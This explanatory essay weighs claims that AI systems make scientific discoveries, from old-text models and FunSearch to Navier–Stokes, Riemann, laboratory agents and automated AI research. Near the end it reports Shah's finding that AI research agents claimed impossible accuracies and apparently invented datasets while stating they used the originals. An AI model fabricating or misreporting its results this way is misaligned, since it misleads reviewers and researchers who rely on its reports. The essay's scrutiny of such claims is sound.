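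These are forecasts, and there is still little evidence for them. Bao and colleagues found in their survey that models rarely propose that an accepted effect does not exist, which is consistent with the worry. But scientists also find an old theory's faults by using it to make precise predictions. Astronomers could notice Mercury's missing 43 arcseconds only because their Newtonian calculations were so precise. AI systems that made predictions more precise across many fields could expose more such anomalies, provided that somebody investigated them instead of inventing something like the planet Vulcan to preserve the old theory.

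### Hassabis's test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an experiment that could replace some of this argument. According to El País' *El test de Einstein* (2026), he suggested at a conference in New Delhi that researchers train a machine on all human knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it discovers general relativity. He expects a system to pass this test in the next decade.

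*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld, 2025) had presented a similar idea a year earlier as a test of superintelligence. A later version with the same title (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) presents it more modestly, as a test of whether AI can produce transformative science. Jeannot suggests stopping in 1905 and asking for special relativity.

The choice of cutoff year changes what the test measures. Einstein published the equivalence principle in 1907, so a model trained on text up to 1911 could have had it in its training data.

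| Text ends | What the model could have read | What it would still have to find |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1900 | Maxwell's equations, the Michelson–Morley result, Mercury's anomaly | Special relativity, the equivalence principle, general relativity |
| 1905, before Einstein's paper | The same, plus Lorentz's later work on the ether | The same |
| 1911 | Special relativity and the equivalence principle | Curved space and time, and the equations of general relativity |
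| 1930 | All of the above, including general relativity | Nothing |

A model that passed Hassabis's version of the test would be remarkable, but it would not have had to make the jump that Zahavy considers the bottleneck. To test Zahavy's argument, researchers would have to end the training text before 1907.

### Models trained on old text

Some researchers have begun to train such models. For his project Machina Mirabilis, Michael Hla trained a model with 3.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on about 22 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text from before 1900. Shalyt and colleagues cite the project as an attempt at Hassabis's test but do not claim that it passed. Hla's version of the test is harder than the original because its earlier cut-off excludes special relativity as well as the equivalence principle.

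Talkie, described in *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026), is a larger model, with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens of English training text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court judgments. Assuming each model made one pass through its text, Talkie took about 47 times as much computation to train as Hla's. The team chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because works published up to then had entered the public domain in the United States. This date rules out any test on relativity, which was already in the scientific literature. Levine and colleagues instead propose later inventions as targets, such as Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and a helicopter patent from 1935.

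Keeping later knowledge out was difficult. A library may record the wrong date for a book, and a modern edition of an old book may have a new introduction or footnotes. The team used a program to remove documents containing anachronistic phrases, but it missed some. An earlier, smaller version of Talkie could identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list laws he had signed. The released version still contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War.

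Teaching the model to hold a conversation brought further risks. Levine and colleagues at first used etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias instead of modern examples. But they then had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from 2026, score Talkie's answers, and trained Talkie to score higher. Its average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. After this training, the smaller version also wrote in modern-style lists, which suggests that training of this kind could pass on modern ideas as well as modern style.

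The team has published two early tests of Talkie on what came after 1930. One measured its surprisal at nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. Surprisal rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This suggests that most later knowledge stayed out of the model, although a few leaked facts would hardly change such an average.

In the other test, models trained on old text tried to write programs in Python, a language from the 1990s, after seeing some examples. They had 100 attempts at each problem. All their correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to an example. For its best answer, Talkie was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding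 of inverse functions. It may, but with 100 attempts a model could also make the right one-character change by luck.

### Why failure would prove little

A model that can barely write one line of Python could not carry out the algebra of general relativity, even if somebody gave it the axioms. Its failure to find relativity would therefore not be evidence about whether machines can make conceptual leaps.

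Researchers can check for this with a control. Levine and colleagues built a "modern twin" of Talkie, using the same design and the same amount of computation but training it on text from the modern web. Researchers could give such a twin the equivalence principle and ask it to work out the consequences. If it failed even though it had read about relativity, the old-text model's failure would probably be due to its size.

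Larger models will help, but old text is limited and often in poor condition. Most of it comes from scanned pages, which software converts to text with many mistakes. In one comparison, a model trained on the uncorrected scanned text learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer software reads the pages more accurately, but it sometimes inserts modern facts, which would spoil the experiment. Talkie was also trained mainly on English text, whereas Einstein, Mach and Planck wrote in German.

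Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of text from before 1931, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Felin and Holweg cite an estimate that the leading models of early 2024 were trained on 13 trillion. A model limited to text from before 1905 would have even less to learn from. So unless developers find ways for models to learn more from the same amount of text, no model trained only on old text will match the systems whose creativity people are debating. Extra training on mathematics could narrow the gap, but the people writing the exercises would already know about relativity and might include hints of it.

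### How a success could mislead

The obvious danger is that text written after the cut-off leaks into the training data. A single misdated physics textbook could contain the whole answer, and a filter that removed 99.9% of later documents would still let through 1,000 out of every million. If a model did produce relativity, researchers would have to search its training text for any explanation of the theory and test whether the model could also state other facts from after the cut-off.

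A prompt can also give the answer away. Asking a model what a person would feel while falling from a roof gives it the idea Einstein was proudest of. Even a neutral question about whether gravity and acceleration are related identifies the two ideas to connect. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues use no old text and instead rewrite famous discoveries as puzzles without the technical terms, so that models cannot simply recite what they know. Models may still recognise the discoveries, though less easily, and whoever writes the puzzle has already decided what the problem is.

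Researchers also help the model, less obviously, when they choose among its outputs. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a sentence that resembles the equivalence principle. A researcher who generates 5,000 answers will find about five such answers and can publish the best. Somebody in 1906 with the same 5,000 answers would not have known which five to keep. A fairer procedure would have the model choose its best answer before anyone reads the others. Researchers could also ask equally leading questions about false theories, such as the planet Vulcan or Lorentz's ether, to see whether the model agrees with those as readily.

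The model's theory should also have to produce numerical results. Science 2.0 distinguishes explaining a known result, such as Mercury's orbit, from predicting one that nobody has measured. General relativity passed the second, harder test in 1919, when astronomers photographed an eclipse and found that starlight bends as it passes the Sun. The theory predicts twice as much bending as a Newtonian estimate. An examiner today can compare the prediction of a model trained on text from before 1919 with the measured value, which that text should not contain. In 1911, Einstein calculated the bending from the equivalence principle alone and got about half the correct value, so a model that merely repeated his early papers would probably get half as well.

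## Results in mathematics and theoretical physics

Mathematicians can check a proof without experiments or observations, and a computer can often check it for them. This makes it easier in mathematics than in other fields to establish that a machine has produced something new and correct. It is harder to determine whether the new part is an answer, a method or a concept, and how much of the work people did by choosing the problem.

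### Search with a verifier

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, showed how a language model that is usually wrong can still make a discovery. One of its problems concerned cap sets, which can be pictured with the card game Set. Each card has four features, such as colour and shape, and each feature has three possible values. Three cards form a line if, for every feature, they are all the same or all different. A cap set is a collection of cards that contains no line. With four features there are 81 cards, and the largest cap set has 20. With eight features there are 6,561 cards, and the largest cap set known before FunSearch had 496.

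FunSearch looked for a larger one in this way:

1. People wrote a short program that goes through the cards in order of priority and keeps each card unless it would complete a line.
2. A language model wrote the function that sets the priorities.
3. A computer ran the program and counted the cards it kept. Functions that crashed or took too long were out.
4. The system stored the best functions, showed the model a few of them and asked for a better one, then went back to step 3.

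Eventually one function kept 512 cards. This is easy to check because any two cards determine the third card on their line. A computer only has to go through the 130,816 pairs and confirm that the third card is not among the 512.

The search is feasible because the system keeps partial successes. Suppose a good function needs three changes, and the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making each one. Making all three at once would take about a billion attempts on average. If each change raises the score and the system keeps it, the average is about 3,000. This approach fails when the first change lowers the score, as in the maze where Lehman and Stanley's robots got stuck in dead ends. FunSearch reduces this risk by developing several separate groups of functions instead of only the current best.

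AlphaEvolve, its successor from 2025, can rewrite whole programs. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (tables) of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs when applied twice. Both systems produced new answers as programs that people can read and learn from. But people chose the problems and how to score the attempts, so in Boden's terms the systems were exploring.

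Proofs are harder to find this way, because a proof with one wrong step normally gets no partial credit. Systems can address this by splitting a proof into smaller statements and checking each one. The usual checker is Lean, a programming language in which people or models write theorems and proofs so that a computer can verify every step.

### The Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than 1,000 problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved ones. According to SoylentNews, Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing research that he had missed, which was useful, but it had not produced new solutions.

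A month later, the company Harmonic said that its model Aristotle had solved problem 124, which asks whether every sufficiently large number is a sum of certain powers. Aristotle took six hours, and a proof checker confirmed the result. But Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, according to whom Erdős discussed the problem in three papers and left out an important condition in two of them. Without the condition, the answer follows from a known theorem. Aristotle's proof was correct, but it solved a version of the problem that Erdős probably did not intend. The checker could not detect this because it only checks whether a proof establishes the statement it is given.

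In December 2025, The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* reported mathematician Johannes Schmitt's claim that GPT-5 had solved an open problem using techniques from a different area of algebraic geometry. Peer review was still pending, but if the claim is right, the solution is an example of what Boden calls combinational creativity.

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved one of Erdős's best-known conjectures by finding a counterexample. Erdős had proposed in 1946 that, among n points on a flat surface, the number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n. Tim Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, observed that the model used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. He still thinks no human should get credit for the solution itself.

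### The Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether the speed of a smooth three-dimensional flow could become infinite in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal system had proved that the speed can become infinite in this way.

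Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* describes the flow as a vortex that spirals towards a central point and stretches along its axis. As the vortex shrinks, it speeds up, but its total energy stays finite. Some terms in the equations become very large and cancel each other exactly.

The institute accepts a proof of any one of four statements, and OpenAI claims to have proved two of them, C and D. Both allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid, while the other two concern a fluid with no outside force. OpenAI's proof therefore answers the prize question but leaves open whether a fluid can break down without an outside force.

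OpenAI used another model, GPT-6 Astra, to translate the proof into Lean and verify it. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians also believe the proof is technically correct but have learned little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that the 166-page manuscript was "not written for humans" and would need serious rewriting. The answer is new, and the proof may also contain a new method that nobody has yet extracted.

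People made the main strategic choices. According to a statement quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI heard rumours on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been solved, and it set its agents to work on all the open ones. The rumours were useful evidence because a problem that somebody has just solved is more likely to be within reach. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* says that the company started with small groups of agents on easier problems. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. OpenAI then put about 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes, and they finished in 88 hours.

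The agents proposed their own approaches to that problem. They produced about 130 billion tokens of text, which would take a person more than 700 years to read without stopping, so nobody is likely to trace where each idea came from by reading alone.

Mathematicians also dispute how independent the work was. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on related problems, with extensive help from Claude and from OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), their work built on a programme started by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Willison quotes Buckmaster as saying he asked whether OpenAI's model had been trained on their Codex sessions, which contained all their drafts. He was told that the model did not look up user data, but got no answer about training.

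*OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (Howlett, 2026) reports that OpenAI has denied all the allegations about the proof's origins and recognises that the two mathematicians were first to solve a version of the Euler problem. What the model was trained on matters for judging originality, because a knowledge cut-off is a good check on copying only if researchers know that the training data contained no unpublished drafts.

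### The October manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts by the same model. Many came with Lean proofs, but the company warned that the others could contain errors. *The Socratic PAUSE* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) uses the release as an example of AI producing results faster than a research community can examine them. At 20 hours per manuscript, one referee would need about eight years of full-time work to check them all.

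So the total of 722 is not a count of established theorems, or of important ones. OpenAI had set up an independent group in September to help review and share new results, after 25 Fields medallists criticised the "misaligned goals" of AI companies and mathematicians. NPR reports that the group has no say in how fast the company pursues new results.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, says where a certain function equals zero, and it implies that the prime numbers are spread out very evenly. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof that he had developed with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean code, with no version for people to read. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that it was correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) The Chinese news site IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reproduces their statement,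 which covers the main ways such a proof can go wrong:

| Possible fault | How the communities ruled it out |
|---|---|
| The formal statement is not the Riemann hypothesis | The statement was already in Mathlib, and experts had vetted it |
| The code does not run properly | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| The code proves something else | Two independent tools compared its theorem with Mathlib's statement |
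| The checker has a bug | Several checkers accepted the proof, including two whose own reliability has a formal proof |

The first check relied on a statement that people had already put into Mathlib, in a project described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). The statement has to be the right one, because a proof checker had approved an answer to the wrong version of Problem 124. The communities' certificate covers the original hypothesis. Alpöge also claims the generalised version, which extends it to a family of similar functions.

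This proof appears to contain a new method. It builds on a proof that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov used a method from calculus that does not work on whole numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says that a series of transformations can replace the calculus method, and that Claude determined how many were needed. Alpöge chose the problem and the general direction, but admits that he is not an expert in some of the mathematics Claude used.

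It is too early to say whether the substitute amounts to a new concept. Specialists told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's outline of the argument does not make sense to them, and that they take it seriously only because of the Lean check. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, reports that one team has already compressed the proof to about 76,000 lines. That is less than half a percent of the original, so most of the code was unnecessary. The shorter proof should be easier to study, though it is still far too long to read like an ordinary paper.

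### Programs that propose their own conjectures

People had posed the problem in all these cases. Jedlička (2026) writes in *Quo Vadis?* that the human scientist's role can now shrink largely to defining the objective, prompting the system and supervising it. Defining the objective may be the hardest part to automate, but some older programs did a little of it.

In the 1980s, the mathematician Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote Graffiti, a program that proposed conjectures about graphs (networks of dots joined by lines). It compared numerical properties of the graphs in its collection and looked for inequalities that held for all of them. One conjecture was that the average distance between two dots is never more than the size of the largest group of dots with no two joined directly. For four dots joined in a row, the average distance is 1.67 and the largest such group has two dots, so the inequality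 holds. Fan Chung proved the conjecture for all connected graphs in 1988.

A program like Graffiti, which generates conjectures about graphs, can easily produce thousands of true but useless inequalities. A later version kept a new conjecture only if it gave a tighter bound than all earlier ones for at least one graph in the collection. This is a simple test of whether a conjecture adds anything, and it does not require a model of why people might care about the conjecture.

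The Ramanujan Machine, published in 2021, looks for formulas for constants such as π and e. It tries huge numbers of continued fractions, which are fractions nested inside fractions, and compares their values with expressions containing the constant. For example, it found

e = 3 − 1/(4 − 2/(5 − 3/(6 − …)))

Stopping after one, two, three and four fractions gives 2.75, 2.7222, 2.7188 and 2.7183, which approach the true value of 2.71828. A match like this could be a coincidence. If the program compared a million fractions with a million expressions, roughly 100 pairs would be expected to match to ten decimal places by chance. Checking the matches to 50 places removes practically all of these coincidences, but agreement to any number of digits does not prove that the two are equal.

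Both programs produce questions that nobody has asked, so they come closer to problem posing than a system that solves the problems it is given. But their designers decided that inequalities between graph properties, or continued fractions for famous constants, were worth looking for. The programs fill in a template and have no way to evaluate whether a different kind of question would be more interesting.

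Anthropic reports that a result from August 2026 began with researchers asking Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The company says Claude failed but proved something else about the same function. Claude offered to write up the result as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Scientific American describes the result as significant progress on a related problem. Claude recognised that a by-product of failed work was worth reporting, which takes some research taste. But the problem was close to the one people had set, and mathematicians already considered it important.

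### Theoretical physics

A proof checker can confirm that a flow in the Navier–Stokes equations breaks down, meaning that its speed becomes infinite, but it cannot confirm that this would happen in water. Water is made of molecules, which cannot move infinitely fast, and the equations would stop describing it long before the speed in them became infinite.

This difference matters much more in quantum gravity, the attempt to reconcile general relativity with quantum theory. In November 2026, the physicist Chandrasekaran posted a preprint on the subject, written with extensive use of GPT-6 Astra. The paper had a mixed reception, and its correctness is still unsettled. Even a full check in Lean would show only that its conclusions follow from its assumptions. Physicists have no direct way to test those assumptions, because they expect the effects of quantum gravity to become strong at energies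 around a million billion times higher than those in the largest particle accelerator. To judge how original GPT-6 Astra's contribution was, they would also need to know whether it proposed the assumptions or only worked out their consequences.

Experiments verify hypotheses much less reliably than Lean verifies proofs. Suppose one hypothesis in 10,000 is true, and a laboratory test detects every true one but also passes 1% of the false ones. About 100 false hypotheses will then pass the test for every true one that does. Generating more hypotheses does not improve that ratio, and each test costs money. In mathematics, a system can make millions of bad guesses and discard nearly all of them at little expense, so its success is weak evidence of how it would do in fields where scientists can afford to test only a few hypotheses.

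## Results from laboratories and from automated AI research

A laboratory can test few ideas, so it matters who chooses which ones to test. When a company announces that AI has made a discovery, the AI may have selected the question, generated the idea, or only planned the tests for an idea people already had.

### From Adam to the Chalmers yeast system

According to King, Jan Żytkow and his colleagues were the first to let an AI program control laboratory equipment directly, in 1990. King's robot scientist, Adam, later investigated what individual yeast genes do. An earlier version, described in *Using a logical model to predict the growth of yeast*, rediscovered what the genes in one biochemical pathway do. In each cycle, the program chose the experiment most likely to refute the largest number of hypotheses, and a robot recorded whether the yeast grew. Adam made 12 discoveries, which King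 called modest but real in Discover's *I, for One, Welcome Our New Robot Scientist Overlords*.

King also worked on a much broader system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, describe how it works:

1. The team collected about 60,000 facts about yeast from scientific databases and wrote them in logical form.
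2. Inductive logic programming, which learns general rules from examples, found 735 patterns in these facts. One of them picks out strains with poor resistance to lithium.
3. A statistical model compared the patterns with measurements of amino acids in yeast strains. This produced 1,933 hypotheses, for example that poor resistance to lithium goes with low levels of arginine.
4. The system selected hypotheses with strong statistical links. Language models designed an experiment for each, such as adding arginine to see whether yeast resists lithium better, and wrote instructions for the robots.
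5. Robots grew the yeast, and a mass spectrometer measured the chemicals inside the cells.
6. The system analysed the results and stored them all, including the failures, in a database.

People chose the subject and the type of hypothesis. They also prepared solutions, carried some sample plates between machines and checked that the experiments were safe. Logical and statistical methods generated the hypotheses, and the language models mainly worked out how to test them.

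The robots tested seven of these hypotheses, involving five amino acids:

| Amino acid added | Source of stress | Predicted resistance | Observed resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arginine | Caffeine | Lower | Lower |
| Glutamate | Spermine | Lower | Lower |
| Glutamate | Formic acid | Lower | Higher |
| Glutamine | Acetic acid | Higher | Lower |
| Lysine | Concentrated sugar | Lower | Higher |
| Arginine | Lithium | Higher | Little change |
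| Proline | Lactic acid | Higher | Little change |

Two predictions were right, and three got the direction of the effect wrong. Where there was an effect, the system predicted its direction no better than chance, although seven experiments are too few to measure its accuracy. The spermine prediction may have been right for the wrong reason, because the hypothesis was that glutamate would build up inside the cells and weaken them, and it did not build up.

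Brunnsåker and colleagues put more weight on the interactions themselves, several of which nobody had reported before. Five of the seven experiments found an interaction, but interactions may be common. Each experiment also used a different amino acid as a control to test whether the effect was specific, and in all seven the control also changed the yeast's growth significantly. Testing randomly chosen pairs would show how much the 60,000 facts had helped.

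The best evidence for the loop came after the formic acid prediction turned out to be wrong. The system then looked for chemicals in the cells whose levels correlated with better growth. It chose aminoadipate, the highest-ranked one the laboratory had, and a new experiment showed that it partly protected yeast from formic acid. Both substances are very toxic to yeast on their own, so the size of the effect is hard to interpret. Nobody had shown this effect before, whereas Krebs had already explained the surprise that KEKADA followed up.

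The database also made one experiment unnecessary. The system proposed that proline would make yeast less resistant to formic acid, then found that proline had been the control in the aminoadipate experiment. Those results did not support the idea.

King still expects people to set research priorities and interpret the wider significance of results, according to *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments* (The Brighter Side of News).

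### Co-Scientist's tournament of ideas

Google's Co-Scientist starts from a research goal that a scientist writes in ordinary language. It uses several agents, which are copies of the Gemini 2.0 model with different instructions. Some agents propose hypotheses and others criticise them. The surviving hypotheses enter a tournament, in which an agent compares two at a time and picks a winner. Other agents then modify or combine the best ones, and the new versions also enter the tournament. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Costa and colleagues, 2026) is the peer-reviewed account in Nature, which Google DeepMind (2026) announced in May.

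Each hypothesis has an Elo rating, like a chess player's. The chance that A should beat B is

1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

A hypothesis rated 1,400 should beat one rated 1,200 about 76% of the time. A hypothesis gains more points for beating a stronger rival than a weaker one. In Bao and colleagues' survey, a language model judged ideas better by comparing them directly than by scoring them separately. But the laboratory results matter much more than the ratings, because a high rating means only that Gemini repeatedly preferred the hypothesis to its rivals, and Gemini may share the mistake that produced it.

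Researchers asked Co-Scientist for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a cancer of the white blood cells. Some of the drugs it suggested slowed the growth of cancer cells in the laboratory, at concentrations that doctors could plausibly use. Many drugs that work on cells in a dish fail in patients. Nature Asia notes that these experiments used cell lines and that the treatments still need rigorous preclinical and clinical testing.

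**Liver fibrosis.** Researchers used Co-Scientist to look for new targets for drugs against scarring of the liver. It proposed some that affect how cells switch genes on and off. Drugs aimed at these targets reduced scarring in organoids, which are small pieces of tissue grown from human cells. PsyPost's *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* also reports significant effects in this laboratory model. As with leukaemia, nobody yet knows whether the effect would carry over to patients.

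José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London studied how certain pieces of DNA, which can help to spread antibiotic resistance, get into many different species of bacteria. They found that the DNA uses tails from a variety of viruses that infect bacteria, and that these tails let it enter different hosts. Before publishing this finding, they gave Co-Scientist the question, and it proposed the same mechanism.

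Testing the system on a result that was not yet in print was a good way to rule out simple copying, although much of the answer had already been published. New Scientist's *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?* (2025) reported that the system had been given a 2023 paper by the same team, which described how the DNA takes tails from viruses. The remaining step was to see that the tails could come from a wider range of viruses than the team had assumed. Penadés said that all the pieces had been published separately and that the system had put them together.

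Swanson did much the same when he connected fish oil with Raynaud's syndrome, and people rightly call that a discovery. In Boden's terms, Co-Scientist's answer was a combination, and it was not historically new because Penadés's team had found it first. Comparing the machine's few days with the scientists' years is also misleading, because the scientists spent much of that time finding out whether the mechanism was real, whereas Co-Scientist only had to suggest it.

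### Robin and Kosmos

FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, built a system called Robin that also interprets experimental data. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* reports that Robin found a possible treatment for a condition that causes vision loss, proposed experiments and analysed the results. In a commentary described by Clinical Laboratory International, Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine sees Robin and Co-Scientist as evidence of a shift towards using AI at every step of the discovery cycle, although people still ran the experiments.

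Kosmos, a later system from FutureHouse, works mainly with papers and existing data. A user gives it a dataset and a broad objective, and it chooses its own analyses. According to Air Street Press' *Can AI discover new science?*, a post on an investor's blog, a typical run takes 12 hours and covers about 1,500 papers. Independent reviewers judged how many of its claims the evidence supported:

| Type of claim | Supported |
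|---|---|
| Based on data analysis | 85.5% |
| Based on the literature | 82.1% |
| Connecting different domains | About 60% |
| All claims | 79.4% |

The overall figure is high partly because most of the claims were of the easier types. If every claim counted equally, the percentages imply that only about an eighth to a quarter of them connected different domains, and those are the claims most likely to contain a new idea. An argument that depended on three such claims, each with a 60% chance of being sound, would have only about a 22% chance of being sound if errors were independent.

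A "supported" claim is also not necessarily new. In one run, Kosmos proposed a causal mechanism linking an enzyme to how tumours cope with chemical stress. Reviewers found many of the individual claims coherent and consistent with the literature, but disagreed about whether the mechanism as a whole was new. Only further experiments can settle whether it is true.

### Molecule.one's laboratory

Maria, a chemistry platform from the Polish company Molecule.one, plans experiments and runs them in a robotic laboratory. In June 2026 the company announced a project with OpenAI, which R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist* describes. Scientists wrote the prompts. GPT-5.4 chose a reaction that is useful for making drugs but often works badly, and suggested that a mild oxidant would improve it. Chemists approved the experiments after minor corrections, and Maria ran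 10,080 reactions.

The average yield, the share of the maximum possible product, rose from 16.6% to 25.2%. Chemists then repeated reactions for 14 pairs of ingredients by hand at a larger scale, and 11 of the pairs gave higher yields with the oxidant, so the improvement did not depend on the robots or on tiny volumes. Four outside chemists judged the finding new enough to publish, though OpenAI calls it an early result.

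The next project, with Google, started much worse. It used Gemini 4 Argon, and Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* reports that the model and Maria conceived and validated a new chemical process in 31 days. The process removes a nitrogen atom and joins two common molecular building blocks through carbon atoms. Chemists usually need several operations to make such compounds, but the new process takes place in one container.

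Accounts differ on who chose the research direction. Inc. Russia says the researchers let the system choose a promising area for itself, while RBC-Ukraine's *ШІ наближає "інопланетну науку"* says they asked it to find a way to remove the nitrogen atom. UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* says people asked for a new reaction in one container and the system proposed removing nitrogen, which would mean that people set the type of problem and the system chose the specific one.

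The system took three days to develop the idea. Later it took 30 minutes to plan 384 experiments, which chemists checked and adjusted. Almost none worked. The chemists found that two ingredients present in nearly all the experiments were incompatible, which neither they nor the system had noticed. But one experiment that left out the problematic ingredient succeeded. People, Gemini and Maria used that result to plan another series, in which 37 of 96 attempts worked. In the final round, six of seven reactions in a single container worked.

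Nearly all of the 384 experiments depended on the same assumption, that two ingredients would mix safely. If the planners had thought there was a 5% chance of a problem, they would have expected to lose about 19 experiments on average, so it would have been worth using one or two to check the ingredients first. They did not check because, like the biologist who overlooked bad plastic dishes, they had not thought of the problem.

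The team eventually made 52 compounds. Inc. Russia reports that 39 had no exact match in two large commercial catalogues, which *Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI* identifies as Enamine REAL and Freedom Space 5.0. This is a weak test of novelty, because a compound that differs from a listed one by a single atom would pass. The range of compounds is better evidence that the reaction is useful, as is the price of its reagent, which is less than a tenth that of a specialised alternative. The system misread some of the papers it cited. The team published the work as a preprint in November, so other chemists have had little time to repeat it.

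### The disputed enzyme

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) then reported an objection from a research group in Copenhagen, which says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

The objection leaves open what Claude contributed. Claude might have repeated what the group told it, added an important step, or reached the same conclusion from public data. Each possibility would justify a different division of credit. A laboratory test of the enzyme cannot show which one happened, because the enzyme could be real and important in all three cases.

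A knowledge cut-off does not help much either, because an unpublished finding can reach a model through a conversation or an uploaded document, as Buckmaster feared his Navier–Stokes drafts had. To assign credit, an independent reviewer would need the dated conversations, the group's laboratory records and a list of the files Claude could use. The reviewer could also give the same model the problem several more times without the group's findings. If it kept reaching the same answer, the claim that it could have found the enzyme system by itself would be much stronger, provided nobody had trained it on them.

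### Detectors without an explanation

There is less dispute about what the physicists and the program each contributed in Krenn's work on gravitational-wave detectors. Physicists chose the goal of detecting fainter signals and wrote down how light behaves in a detector. A program then searched for arrangements of mirrors, lasers and other parts. Nobody has built a full-size detector from the designs it found.

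A laboratory could build one of these designs even though Krenn's team cannot explain the idea behind them. But without that explanation, physicists cannot easily tell which parts are essential or how to use the same idea in another instrument. They also cannot be sure how a design would perform with a fault that the calculations left out, and building a full-size detector to find out would be very expensive.

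The Chalmers results are almost the opposite. The claim that aminoadipate protects yeast from formic acid is easy to understand and cheap to test, but it adds little to knowledge of yeast. Neither project has yet given scientists a new principle they can apply elsewhere.

### AI systems that do AI research

AI research seems easier to automate, because most experiments run on a computer and need no robots. Some machine-written papers have passed peer review. Undark reports that a conference accepted three of four papers by Carl, a system from the company Autoscience Institute, though people had helped to varying degrees. According to Air Street Press, one of three papers by Sakana AI's AI Scientist-v2 passed the acceptance threshold for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. A workshop is less selective than the main conference, and reviewers usually read a paper without rerunning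 its experiments.

Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and his colleagues examined how such systems reach their results. They put errors into a dataset so that no honest method could score close to 100%. For example, if a tenth of the answers in a test are random mistakes, even a perfect model will agree with only about 90% of them. AI Scientist-v2 reported accuracies of 95% and sometimes 100%. It and another system, Agent Laboratory, also seemed to invent datasets at times while stating in their reports that they had used the original ones. Shah's team built a program to detect these faults and others, such as choosing favourable datasets and reporting only positive results. The team advises journals to inspect the code and the log of the whole process as well as the finished paper.

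Kirgis and colleagues (2026) used a more demanding test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, ended similarly.

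The agents failed even though the researchers had already chosen good questions for them. Writing and running the code was not the obstacle. However, the researchers judged the agents' work knowing how they had answered the questions themselves, and may have been hard on a different approach. Two papers are far too few to estimate how often agents would succeed, and newer models have since overtaken the ones these agents used. Independent reviewers who compared the human and machine results without knowing which was which would give a fairer verdict.

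AI companies' own measures of how much of their research is automated mostly count work within projects that people have chosen.

### The failures that nobody announces

Most of these results come from the organisations that built the systems, and several of these organisations sell access to their technology. They have much more reason to report successes than failures. If one company succeeds in five of 50 projects and another in five of six, and both announce only their successes, they look equally good, although their success rates are 10% and 83%.

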